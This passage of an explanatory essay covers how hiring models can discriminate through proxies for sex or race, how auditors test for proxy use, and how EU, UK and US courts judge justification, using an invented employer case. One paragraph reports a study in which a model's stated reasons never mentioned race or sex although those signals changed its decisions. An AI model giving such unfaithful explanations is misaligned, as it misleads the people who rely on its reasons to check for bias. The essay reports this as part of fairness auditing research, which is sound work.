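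The principle is especially important for models, because an employer who controls for enough variables can make any gap disappear. The invented model scores identical applications identically, so an analyst who controls for every input will find no disparity, however well those inputs reveal sex. Controlling for the score alone would also remove the disparity, since everyone with a score of 75 passes.

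Some controls are still necessary. In the United States, *Wards Cove* directs courts to compare qualified people, and the UK Act requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of those compared. If the law requires a licence for the job, including applicants without one could create a gap that the model did not cause. Controlling for performance ratings is more doubtful, because if managers underrated women, the ratings already reflect the disadvantage. For each control, the women should ask whether the employer has a reason, independent of the model, to treat applicants differently on that basis. If its only reason is that the feature helps the model predict, then on the reasoning in *Naeem* the employer should have to defend the feature as part of its justification, and the comparison should still include everyone who applied.

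## Testing whether a model uses a proxy

At the first stage of an indirect claim, the women need only the model's results. But to claim direct discrimination, they have to identify a proxy inextricably linked to sex and show that the model used it against them. The employer also needs to know what the model relies on to be able to defend particular features as signs of ability, and nobody can correct the model without knowing what to change.

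An auditor usually starts by measuring proxy capacity, which is how well the inputs predict a person's sex. The auditor then measures proxy use by changing the inputs or the model's internal workings and checking whether the decisions change. The auditor should repeat the tests under different conditions, because a small change in a test can reverse its result.

The employer may already have run such tests, but the women might not be able to see the results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff asked for Workday's bias-testing data. Swisher reports that the court refused the request in May 2026, after accepting that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and that the testing served as legal advice. The women's own expert may therefore have to repeat the tests, using underlying data that might still be available in discovery.

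### How much a single feature reveals

The simplest measures of capacity are measures of association. Correlation shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can miss other patterns. Mutual information covers any pattern, and it also works for categories such as job titles. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

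Here X is the feature, Y is the protected characteristic, and p(x, y) is the share of people with a particular combination of the two. The sum covers every combination. If the feature and the characteristic are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm and the total are zero. The total is measured in bits. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, a feature that always reveals a person's sex scores 1 bit.

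Weerts and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The feature with the highest score for sex was "relationship" (a person's position in the household), at 0.271. For race, it was native country, at 0.094. Neither score is close to 1, but the counts behind the relationship score suggest a much stronger link with sex.

| | Husband | Wife | Not in family | Own child | Unmarried | Other relative |
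|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 2,328 | 5,870 | 3,376 | 3,928 | 689 |
| Men | 19,715 | 3 | 6,713 | 4,205 | 1,197 | 817 |

"Husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex almost perfectly, while "own child" and "not in family" reveal very little. The score averages over all of these categories, so an auditor who looked only at the score might have accepted the feature. A model that marked down wives would harm 2,328 women and three men. Weerts and colleagues consider "husband" and "wife" almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, because the words are gendered.

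Scores from different audits may also use different units. The counts in the table give about 0.27 with natural logarithms and 0.39 with the base-2 logarithms in the formula above. Either way, knowing the relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, and that percentage is easier to compare between audits.

### Looking for the most revealing value

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test based on a feature's most revealing value instead of an average. For each category, or each range of a numerical feature, the analyst calculates the share of people in it who belong to the protected group. If the largest share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy.

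A fixed threshold such as 95% would be easy to reach for a group that makes up 80% of the population and very hard for one that makes up 3%. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, B, which is how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside it. The threshold then depends on π, the group's share of the population:

T = (B × π) ÷ (1 − π + B × π)

When B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. Women are 40% of the invented employer's applicants, so their threshold is 93%. Women wrote 120 of the 125 applications that contain the word "women's", or 96%, so the test flags the word. The mutual information between the word and sex is only about 0.013 bits, because nearly 99% of applications don't contain the word.

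Sharma compared the test with five common measures on 10,000 artificial records. The protected group made up 20% of people, and the threshold was 83%. The table gives some of the results for the strongest proxies.

| How the feature reveals the group | Largest share found | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 95% | 0.315 | 0.65 |
| One narrow range of values reveals membership | 91% | 0.147 | 0.02 |
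| A yes/no feature that 1% of people have reveals membership | 92% | 0.014 | 0.19 |

On the Adult data, Sharma found that the test flagged "husband", "wife" and several native countries. About 95% of the people from the Philippines were Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information ranked the United States above the Philippines as a proxy for this group, although only 1% of the people from the United States belonged to it. A high score can mean that people with a value rarely belong to a group, which isn't what a claimant from that group needs to show.

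The test examines only one feature at a time, which is a serious limitation for learned proxies. In the earlier calculation, 101 weak features together predicted sex correctly 98% of the time. Each was only 1.5 times as common in one sex as in the other, so all of them would pass the test. The organisation also chooses B itself. Sharma suggests using variables that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, but that could make current practice the standard for the test. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

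Estimated group labels can also make a feature value seem less closely tied to a group than it is. Suppose an analyst's method gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% probability. If 95% of the people with a certain feature value are members, the estimated share will be only 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction doesn't work for a feature such as zip code if the analyst estimated the labels from addresses.

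Sharma also proposes altering a flagged feature instead of deleting it. In California census data, a low level of education counted as a proxy for one racial category when B was set to only 3. A second model adjusted the education values to make them less revealing of race. At three settings of that model, the altered feature kept between 51% and 89% of what education had added to predictions of income.

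### How much the features reveal together

An auditor can measure a combination's capacity to predict sex by training a second model to guess sex from the first model's inputs. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the employer uses, so that it can detect the same kinds of combination. A simple formula might miss the girls' school proxy, which depends on two features together, but a decision tree could detect it.

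*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applied this method to several standard datasets. The method's score is the probability that the second model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score for sex in the Adult data was above 0.9, while two other datasets scored below 0.7. When the researchers biased the outcomes in the training data against a group, models trained on data with strong proxies became much less fair. In the two datasets with weak proxies, even the maximum bias made no significant difference to fairness. This fits the invented case, where the managers' preference for men could enter the model only through features that reveal sex.

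The same method works on text. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymised profiles, each under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still correctly identified whether the name had been male or female for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. One of the best clues was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a résumé might therefore add a sign of her sex without knowing it.

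Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested which parts of a résumé reveal most about an applicant. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, choosing details stereotypical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Given only the languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 at guessing gender, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.77 when activities were added, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Real applicants are less stereotypical, so these figures probably overstate what an ordinary résumé reveals.

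The order in which such a test removes details affects its result. Tan and colleagues found that languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, but they always removed languages last, so they never tested the other details alone. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave 620 résumés the same language entry and varied only the description of community work, activities and interests. The models still identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time, so an employer could not solve the problem by deleting only the language field.

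### Removing or changing features

A model's ability to infer a protected characteristic from its inputs is weak evidence that it uses that characteristic. When Chen and Xiao asked their nine models to score the résumés for a job, any common effect of a minority background was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

An auditor can test whether a model uses a proxy by ablation, which means removing or neutralising some features and running the model again on the same applications. Suppose the women's expert neutralises the text features for hobbies and phrasing by giving every applicant the average value of each. The men's pass rate falls from 30% to 27.4% and the women's rises from 21% to 24.9%, so the selection ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.91. The model still passes 2,640 people, but with 156 more women and 156 fewer men.

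This is good evidence that the text features account for most of the gap. It doesn't prove that they do so by revealing sex, since the text might also describe skills that more of the men had. The expert could check whether the text features still improve the predictions once the model receives sex as an input. The remaining gap of 2.5 points is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the model may use other proxies as well.

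Ablation can mislead if features overlap, as the 101 weak features do, so an auditor should remove them in groups and try several groupings. The altered applications may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's scores for them may mean little. A successful ablation also does not show that retraining without those features would solve the problem, because the new model might learn other proxies.

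An auditor can test whether a proxy affected one woman's application by changing a single input. If she was rejected with a score of 68 but would have been accepted with a score of 71 without the word "women's", the word caused her rejection. Weerts and colleagues think claimants are most likely to succeed when they can show a worse outcome of this kind. The test is harder to apply to a loose combination of features, such as a "female" writing style, because an auditor would have to define the style before changing it and nothing else.

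Changing one input can also miss its effects on other inputs. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that selects software engineers by their years of programming experience and gives almost no weight to their degree subject. Changing only the subject in an applicant's file hardly affects the score. But if the applicant had actually studied software engineering, they would have started programming earlier, and the extra experience would have raised their score. An auditor has to decide which of these effects to include, and the other side can dispute the auditor's assumptions.

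### Paired applications

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by writing pairs of applications that differ in only one signal. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs each. The candidates in each pair had the same education and employment history, but one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The model had to output a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

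Only pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives white candidates an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

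If a model consistently treats the paired candidates differently, the signal must be the cause, but the result applies only to that signal. Tan and colleagues removed names and varied hobbies, activities and the other details instead. When 18 models scored each résumé separately, the versions with male-associated details ranked above those with female-associated details in all four ethnic groups. A model that favours women's names might therefore still give a résumé a lower score for listing hobbies associated with women.

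A hobby, unlike a name, may also be relevant to the job. Membership in a robotics club, for example, might suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues doubt that job relevance explains all of their results, because the groups ranked in a similar order for male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations.

### Asking which features mattered

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a score. For a simple model that adds up weighted features, an auditor can work out the contributions from the weights. For an image model, a saliency map highlights the pixels where a small change would alter the prediction most. Weerts and colleagues point out that such a map may show that a prediction depends on a person's face without showing whether skin colour is the reason.

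Attribution has the same difficulty with a résumé. A report that netball lowered a score by three points is useful only to someone who knows that more women than men play netball. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves formally that, under its definition, an analysis cannot identify a proxy without background knowledge about the protected characteristic. An auditor can therefore use attribution to decide where to look, but still has to test capacity separately.

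The reasons a language model gives for its decision are poor evidence of what influenced it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Asking for reasons also doesn't reliably make decisions fairer. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew slightly when models had to explain their decisions, though the effect varied between models.

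### Examining and editing the model itself

An auditor with full access to a language model can study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Probing means training a classifier to predict a person's sex from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the model represents sex, but the model may not use that information in its decision.

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about race or sex by editing its activations. Karvonen and Marks ran models on texts that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as names, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that corresponded to race or sex. They then had the models screen real résumés, and moved every activation along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. If this edit shrinks a gap in interview rates, the model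 was probably using the information.

The edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to below 2.5 on the four open models the researchers tested. They also replaced names with a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college may suggest other things about a candidate, such as prestige, but an edit the researchers had built from a separate set of texts about race removed much of the gap. This is the best evidence in these studies that a feature mattered because of the characteristic it revealed.

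Editing a model's direction for race is not a conclusive test, because that direction may also carry information about something that correlates with race. The edit can also damage the model. One edited model lost 3.7 percentage points on a general knowledge test. An employer that rents a commercial language model usually has no access to its activations, so neither side in a lawsuit could run the test without the developer's help.

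Internal tests can still reveal things that outputs do not. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that corresponded to expertise, and showed that moving activations along it changed hiring decisions. It concluded that tests of behaviour often underestimate the differences between groups in a model's activations. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, and those of gender and race towards higher chances. The models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates, so an auditor who tests only for sex and race could miss the group with the strongest claim.

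### Checking whether the result is stable

Results for language models can depend heavily on the instructions. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of less than 2 percentage points in simple tests of open models. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for one model rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Asking three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An audit should therefore use the employer's actual instructions and job descriptions.

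The result of a test can also depend on the form of answer it requires. Chen and Xiao asked models to compare pairs of résumés and did not allow ties. In one comparison, the selection ratio for minority candidates was 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. The form of the answer might also help explain why two studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo disagree. An and colleagues asked it for a score out of 100 and found that it favoured women, while Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no and found that it favoured men.

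An auditor who runs enough tests will also find apparent discrimination by chance. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons on a model that treats everyone alike, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, who planned 36 comparisons in advance for hiring, lending and medical decisions. None remained significant after correction, and asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results almost as much as the demographic signals did.

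The risk is especially high when searching for combinations of features, because there are so many possible combinations. An expert who searched the invented employer's records for any combination that only women share would certainly find some. The women's expert should therefore search for proxies in one part of the records and confirm them in another. Leininger and colleagues repeated their analysis on 30 random divisions of their data, and *Fachkraft* was selected as a clue every time.

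### Swisher's shortcut

These audits are slow and leave the parties much to argue about. Swisher proposes a simpler test, which measures the mutual information between the model's decision and the protected characteristic, so nobody would have to identify a proxy. If the result exceeded a limit, perhaps 0.1 bits, the law would presume discrimination. In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits.

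The invented model is nowhere near that limit. Men who passed are 18% of all applicants, men who failed are 42%, women who passed are 8.4% and women who failed are 31.6%. Using the formula:

0.18 × log₂(0.18 ÷ 0.1584) + 0.42 × log₂(0.42 ÷ 0.4416) + 0.084 × log₂(0.084 ÷ 0.1056) + 0.316 × log₂(0.316 ÷ 0.2944) = about 0.007 bits

The selection ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, but the mutual information is less than a tenth of Swisher's suggested limit of 0.1 bits. With the men's pass rate at 30%, the women's would have to fall to about 3% to reach that limit. The model rejects most men and most women, so you can infer little about someone's sex from the fact that they failed. Using the full scores instead of pass or fail would raise the mutual information only to about 0.014 bits, if the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier.

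High mutual information would not prove that a model used a proxy either, since a licence that the job requires could produce the same results. Swisher would allow the employer to rebut the presumption, and accepts that lawmakers would need to adjust the limit with experience. But a lower limit would still be a poor guide to the disadvantage, because mutual information can fall while the disadvantage grows. At the much stricter cut-off considered earlier, the selection ratio would worsen from 0.70 to 0.54, while the mutual information would fall to about 0.0025 bits.

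## Judging whether the disadvantage is justified

The women have shown that 30% of men and 21% of women pass, so the hypothetical employer now has to justify requiring a score of at least 70. It answers that 65% of the applicants its model passes later perform well. This figure comes from the 300 people the recruiter hired, since only they did the job. A year later, their managers rated 195 of them as good performers, and the employer assumes that the rest of the 2,640 applicants who passed would have performed well at the same rate.

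People who write a rule usually have a reason for it, and a court can ask whether that reason is good. When a model learns to favour particular hobbies or phrases, nobody at the company had a reason for those preferences, so the employer has to justify them afterwards with evidence of how well the model works.

### The European standard

The Court of Justice set the standard in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986). Bilka, a German department store company, excluded some part-time workers from its occupational pension scheme, which affected far more women than men. Bilka said it wanted to employ as few part-timers as possible. The court held that this aim could justify the exclusion if the measures met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and were appropriate and necessary for meeting it. The German court had to decide whether Bilka's measures passed this test. An employer's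 aim can therefore be purely commercial, but the employer has to prove that the need exists.

The European Court of Human Rights requires an "objective and reasonable" justification, meaning a legitimate aim and means reasonably proportionate to it. This test doesn't list necessity as a separate question. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the outcome depends on all the circumstances of a case, so it is not always clear in advance whether a practice is lawful.

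UK courts follow *Bilka*, and the Supreme Court explained how in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Mr Homer was a legal adviser for a police database. In 2005, his employer introduced a pay structure that required a law degree for the top grade. He met every other condition, but he was 62 when he was graded and due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years.

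Lady Hale held that the employment tribunal was wrong to treat the words "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable. A measure must be an appropriate means of achieving the aim and also reasonably necessary for it, and the tribunal must compare the measure's impact on the group with the importance of the aim to the employer. The tribunal must do this weighing itself, and it is not enough that a reasonable employer might think the measure justified.

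Lady Hale also treated the employer's aim of recruiting and retaining good staff as two separate aims. The prospect of a top grade for graduates might attract new recruits without helping to keep experienced people like Mr Homer. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the tribunal, which decided that the degree requirement was not justified, according to Brightmine (2012), an employment law service.

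### Whether the model serves the employer's aims

The invented employer might say that it uses the model to save recruiters' time and to find people who will do the job well. Both aims are legitimate, but saving time cannot justify this model. Any method of reducing 10,000 applications to 2,640, including a lottery, would save the recruiters about as much reading. The employer therefore has to show that the model finds better staff.

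A learned criterion is harder to justify than a requirement such as a law degree, which has an obvious connection with giving legal advice even if experience can replace it. A mixture of hobbies and phrasing has no obvious connection with most jobs, so the employer needs data to show one. The model's accuracy in training does not show this connection, since it measures only agreement with managers' past decisions about whom to invite.

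Sargeant and colleagues apply the UK test to systems that withhold uncertain predictions and leave the decision to a person. They conclude that this is an appropriate way to reduce errors only if people make fewer errors in those cases. The evidence does not clearly show that they do. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical employer has to show that its model has improved hiring.

The 65% figure doesn't show this without a comparison. Suppose that the year before, when recruiters read every application, 186 of the 300 people hired (62%) performed well. With the model, nine more hires performed well, a difference of three percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 3.9 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about 45% of the time. The recruiter also chose the 300 from everyone who passed, which may explain some of the result. Nobody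 knows how the 7,360 rejected applicants would have performed.

### Proof, necessity and balance in CHEZ

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied each stage of the test to a Bulgarian electricity company in *CHEZ* (2015). The company had placed meters six to seven metres high in a mainly Roma district and less than two metres high elsewhere. If this was not direct discrimination, the company still had to justify it. The court said judges must interpret justification strictly where a practice disadvantages an ethnic group.

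The court accepted the company's aims of preventing fraud, protecting people from injury and keeping the supply secure. But the company had called damage and illegal connections "common knowledge" and offered no evidence of them. The court required it to prove their extent and, since the practice was about 25 years old, to give precise reasons why a major risk remained. An employer that relies on an old model, or on a general belief that data-driven hiring works, would have the same difficulty.

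Putting meters out of reach probably did prevent tampering, so the court had little doubt that the practice was appropriate. It was necessary only if less restrictive measures would not have worked. Bulgaria's equality body told the court that other suppliers had returned their meters to a normal height and used other techniques. EU Law Analysis (2015), a legal blog, reported that one of them, EVN, had done so in another mainly Roma district, where residents paid 95% of charges.

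Even if no other measure was as effective, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the harm. Residents could barely check their own consumption, and the practice was offensive and stigmatising. It also applied to everyone in the district, although most had apparently done nothing wrong. The Court of Justice thought these disadvantages appeared disproportionate, but left the final assessment to the Bulgarian court. Before that court ruled, the company agreed to change the height of the meters, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*.

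CHEZ treated individual customers as risks because of where they lived. A hiring model does something similar when it gives a woman a lower score because applicants with similar hobbies did badly in the past. The comparison is imperfect because a private rejection email is less humiliating than a meter on a pylon, but losing the chance of a job is still a serious harm. Lady Hale wanted the tribunal to weigh Mr Homer's loss even though he had lost only the benefits of a higher grade.

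Suppose a larger study confirmed that the model raises the share of good performers from 62% to 65%. The employer would get nine more good performers in every 300 people it hired. If women had passed at the men's rate, 1,200 of them would have reached the recruiter instead of 840. A European judge would first ask whether another model could achieve the same gain with less harm. If none could, the judge would have to decide whether nine more good performers justify excluding those 360 women at the first stage, and could reasonably decide that they don't.

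### Job-relatedness in the United States

In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost because it had never studied whether its tests measured ability to do the job. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the employer had a study, but the U.S. Supreme Court found it inadequate and explained why.

Albemarle ran a paper mill with about 650 employees. Until 1964, it reserved its skilled lines of work for white people. Applicants for those lines had to pass the Beta Examination, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and the Wonderlic test that Duke Power had also used. Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests, which means checking whether scores are related to job performance. The psychologist spent half a day at the mill and left its officials to conduct the study unsupervised. They compared the test scores of 105 employees, only four of them Black, with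 rankings by two supervisors.

A trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were job-related. The Supreme Court found four serious defects in it, and a hiring model's validation could easily have the same ones.

| Defect in Albemarle's study | A similar defect in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Beta scores had a significant correlation with the rankings in only three of eight lines of work, and nobody had analysed the skills each job required | The employer validates the model on sales staff but also uses it to hire accountants |
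| Supervisors ranked employees by who "did a better job", without a common standard | Each manager decides what "performing well" means |
| Most of the jobs studied were near the top of their lines, while new workers would start lower down | The study covers team leaders, but the model screens trainees |
| The employees studied were experienced and almost all white, while applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white | Nearly everyone in the study is a man |

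The Court also noted that some white employees in senior jobs could not pass the tests. The invented employer could check for the same problem by running the model on its current employees' original applications. If many good employees would have scored below 70, the cut-off would be hard to defend. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, a set of university teaching notes, cites a similar rule in the federal guidelines on selection tests, under which cut-off scores should be consistent with normal proficiency in the workforce.

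In *Albemarle*, the U.S. Supreme Court approved the guidelines' standard that scores must be "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior", which a test can meet without being perfect. The Court went further in the employer's favour in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a test for police recruits. According to the dissent, it accepted a relationship between test scores and results in police training courses as sufficient validation. An employer may therefore be able to validate a test against a measure other than job performance. But training results at least record what recruits did, whereas the invented model was trained on decisions that reflect managers' opinions of applicants.

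The guidelines may not last. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC was projected to take final action in November on its plan to rescind its part of them. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 also takes a weaker view of business necessity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) explains that the opinion complicates employers' decisions on whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. But *Albemarle* is still a Supreme Court decision, and an employer that stops testing may have nothing to show a judge if an applicant sues.

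### Housing and credit

Landlords and lenders cannot justify a practice by linking it to job performance, so US law applies related standards to them. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and compared the defence to business necessity. As Kim and Eisler recount, the Court also warned that liability must not "displace valid governmental and private priorities". This gives housing providers some room to choose their own aims. A landlord could defend a tenant-screening model by showing that its scores predict unpaid rent.

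The official commentary on the federal credit rules long allowed a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably meet that need just as well with less unequal effects. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from those rules.

Accuracy is a better defence in lending than in hiring, because a lender wants to predict repayment and can record it directly, whereas an employer may have to rely on a manager's opinion of someone's performance. Even so, a lender sees repayments only from the people it accepted, and charging someone a higher interest rate can itself make them more likely to default.

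### Whether accuracy justifies a learned proxy

Accuracy is a serious defence for a model tested against a fair measure of performance. *Bilka* requires an employer to show a real need, and a model that predicts performance meets the need for capable staff. The employer can also test the model on thousands of people, which is more testing than Duke Power did of its diploma requirement or most companies do of their interviewers' judgement. If judges rejected every model that used a feature correlated with sex, employers might go back to relying on managers' judgement alone, which could be both less accurate and more biased.

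Finding a fair measure is difficult. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and unreliable public transport will make them late more often, even if they are better at the job in other ways. A model that predicts lateness perfectly could therefore reject the better workers.

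Managers' ratings have a similar weakness, because managers who preferred men when issuing invitations may also prefer them when rating staff. Albemarle's study had this problem, and under the guidelines the Court quoted, employers should examine ratings closely for bias. A court might also refuse to accept that women's work is generally worse, as the Court of Justice did in *Danfoss*.

A biased model can also create the evidence that seems to confirm it. Mezei and Träger describe a theoretical study by Baek and Makhdoumi (2023) in which two groups start with equal skills but employers are slightly less likely to hire from one of them. Members of that group get fewer chances to prove themselves, so employers underestimate them further in each round of hiring. An employer that validated its model on records from the later rounds would be testing it against data that the model's own bias had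 helped to produce.

Even if performance is measured perfectly, the model's overall accuracy does not show that the employer needs the proxy. Suppose that men and women are equally able, and that a score based only on ability has a correlation of 0.50 with performance. Deducting enough from every woman's score to produce the actual pass rates of 30% for men and 21% for women lowers the correlation only to about 0.495. A study of 300 employees could not detect a change that small, so a model with a pointless penalty for women could pass an ordinary validation.

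The overall figure can also hide errors about each group. Of the 300 people the employer hired, 108 of 180 men (60%) and 87 of 120 women (72.5%) performed well. If the employer had given every recruit a 65% chance of success, it would have overestimated the men's chances and underestimated the women's. Sargeant and colleagues call this a failure of calibration within groups, and consider a claim stronger if the disadvantage comes from such a failure and the developer could have corrected it.

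The women could add that the difference between 60% and 72.5% is more than two standard errors and suggests the model required more of women than of men. This is useful evidence but not proof, because an average for everyone hired is a poor guide to the applicants who scored close to 70, whose results the cut-off decides.

Critics also object that correlation does not establish job-relatedness. *Albemarle* complicates this objection, because under that case a significant correlation with important parts of the work is evidence that a test is job-related. But if managers gave men higher ratings, sex would correlate with the ratings, and an employer could not defend preferring men on that basis. The same should apply to a feature that predicts ratings only because it reveals sex.

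The employer could answer by checking whether the disputed features predict performance among women alone and among men alone. If women with a certain hobby do better work than other women, and the same is true of men, the hobby provides information about performance that sex does not.

### Whether the employer must be able to explain the model

Kim and Eisler doubt that an employer can defend a model it cannot interpret, because they think the employer must explain why the model's particular features and weights are necessary. This would be a serious problem for employers that use large language models, whose developers cannot fully explain why a résumé received a particular score.

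Kim and Eisler probably overstate the American employer's burden on job-relatedness, because an employer can show that high scorers do better work without knowing why the model's scores predict this. It can likewise validate a written test without explaining why each question predicts performance. None of the four defects in *Albemarle* was a failure to explain why the tests worked. The Court objected to the choice of jobs, the people studied and the way supervisors judged them, and an employer could avoid all of these mistakes with a model it does not understand.

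Their argument is stronger in Europe, where the employer must also show necessity. But experiments can provide much of the information that an explanation would. The women's expert has already rescored the applications with the text features neutralised. The employer could check how well the original and altered scores each predict employees' later performance. If the original scores did no better than the altered ones, the text features would not be necessary, whatever they measure.

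An employer that cannot explain a model's patterns lacks a reason to expect them to continue. A hobby that predicted good work among last year's recruits may no longer do so once more people take it up or applicants learn to mention it. In *CHEZ*, the company had to give reasons why the risk still existed. An employer that cannot give reasons would have to repeat its validation regularly, and start again whenever it retrained the model or its supplier replaced it.

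### Evidence for each court

The cases on justification concerned rules and tests that people had chosen. The table applies them to learned criteria, so its entries are predictions.

| Where the claim is heard | Evidence that could be enough | Evidence that probably would not be |
|---|---|---|
| EU national court | Recent results showing that the model finds better staff, that the features harming women contribute to this, and that the gain outweighs the harm | The 65% figure alone, or a general claim that models are more objective than people |
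| UK employment tribunal | The same, with separate proof for each aim the employer relies on | Proof that a reasonable employer would have bought the model |
| European Court of Human Rights, if a public authority used the model | A legitimate aim, a fair balance, and an analysis of the results for the affected group | Proof that the authority meant no harm |
| US court, employment | A professional study that links the scores to important parts of this job, with a clear standard of performance and people similar to the applicants | Accuracy in predicting managers' invitations, or a hurried study that the employer controlled |
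| US court, housing or credit | Proof that the scores predict unpaid rent or defaults | Accuracy in copying past approvals |

On its present evidence, the invented employer should lose everywhere. It has no common standard for "performing well", and it cannot distinguish the model's contribution from chance or from the recruiter's judgement. If a proper study confirmed the three-point gain, the outcome could depend on the jurisdiction. A European court could still find that nine more good employees do not justify turning away 360 women. An American court would probably accept the model as job-related, and the women would then have to produce a better one.

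## Comparing the model with less discriminatory alternatives

Suppose a larger study confirms that 65% of the applicants the model passes would do the job well, and an American court accepts the model as job-related. The women can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the employer's needs with less harm to women. Their expert proposes two alternatives. One is a new version of the model, chosen after retraining it many times. The other is the original model with its text features neutralised, which the expert had already used to test for a proxy. Each would pass 2,640 people, so the recruiter would have no extra work.

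| Model | Men who pass | Women who pass | Selection ratio | Those passed who perform well | Good performers in 300 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,800 (30%) | 840 (21%) | 0.70 | 65% | 195 |
| Retrained | 1,680 (28%) | 960 (24%) | 0.86 | 64% | 192 |
| Text features neutralised | 1,644 (27.4%) | 996 (24.9%) | 0.91 | 61% | 183 |

The performance figures for the alternatives are estimates, because the employer never hired the people who would pass only under the alternatives. Neither alternative closes the gap between men and women, but an alternative only has to cause a smaller disadvantage than the model does.

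### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Many models can predict about equally well, a phenomenon computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose five men and five women apply for another job, and three of the men and three of the women would do it well. One model passes all three capable men, one unsuitable man and two of the capable women. A second model passes two of the capable men, one unsuitable man and all three capable women. Each model makes two mistakes in ten decisions, but the first passes women at half the rate of men, while the second passes both at the same rate.

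Developers come across less discriminatory models in ordinary work. Training usually involves some randomness, for example in which past records are used, so retraining on the same file can produce a different model. A developer who checks only accuracy won't notice that one version rejects more women than another.

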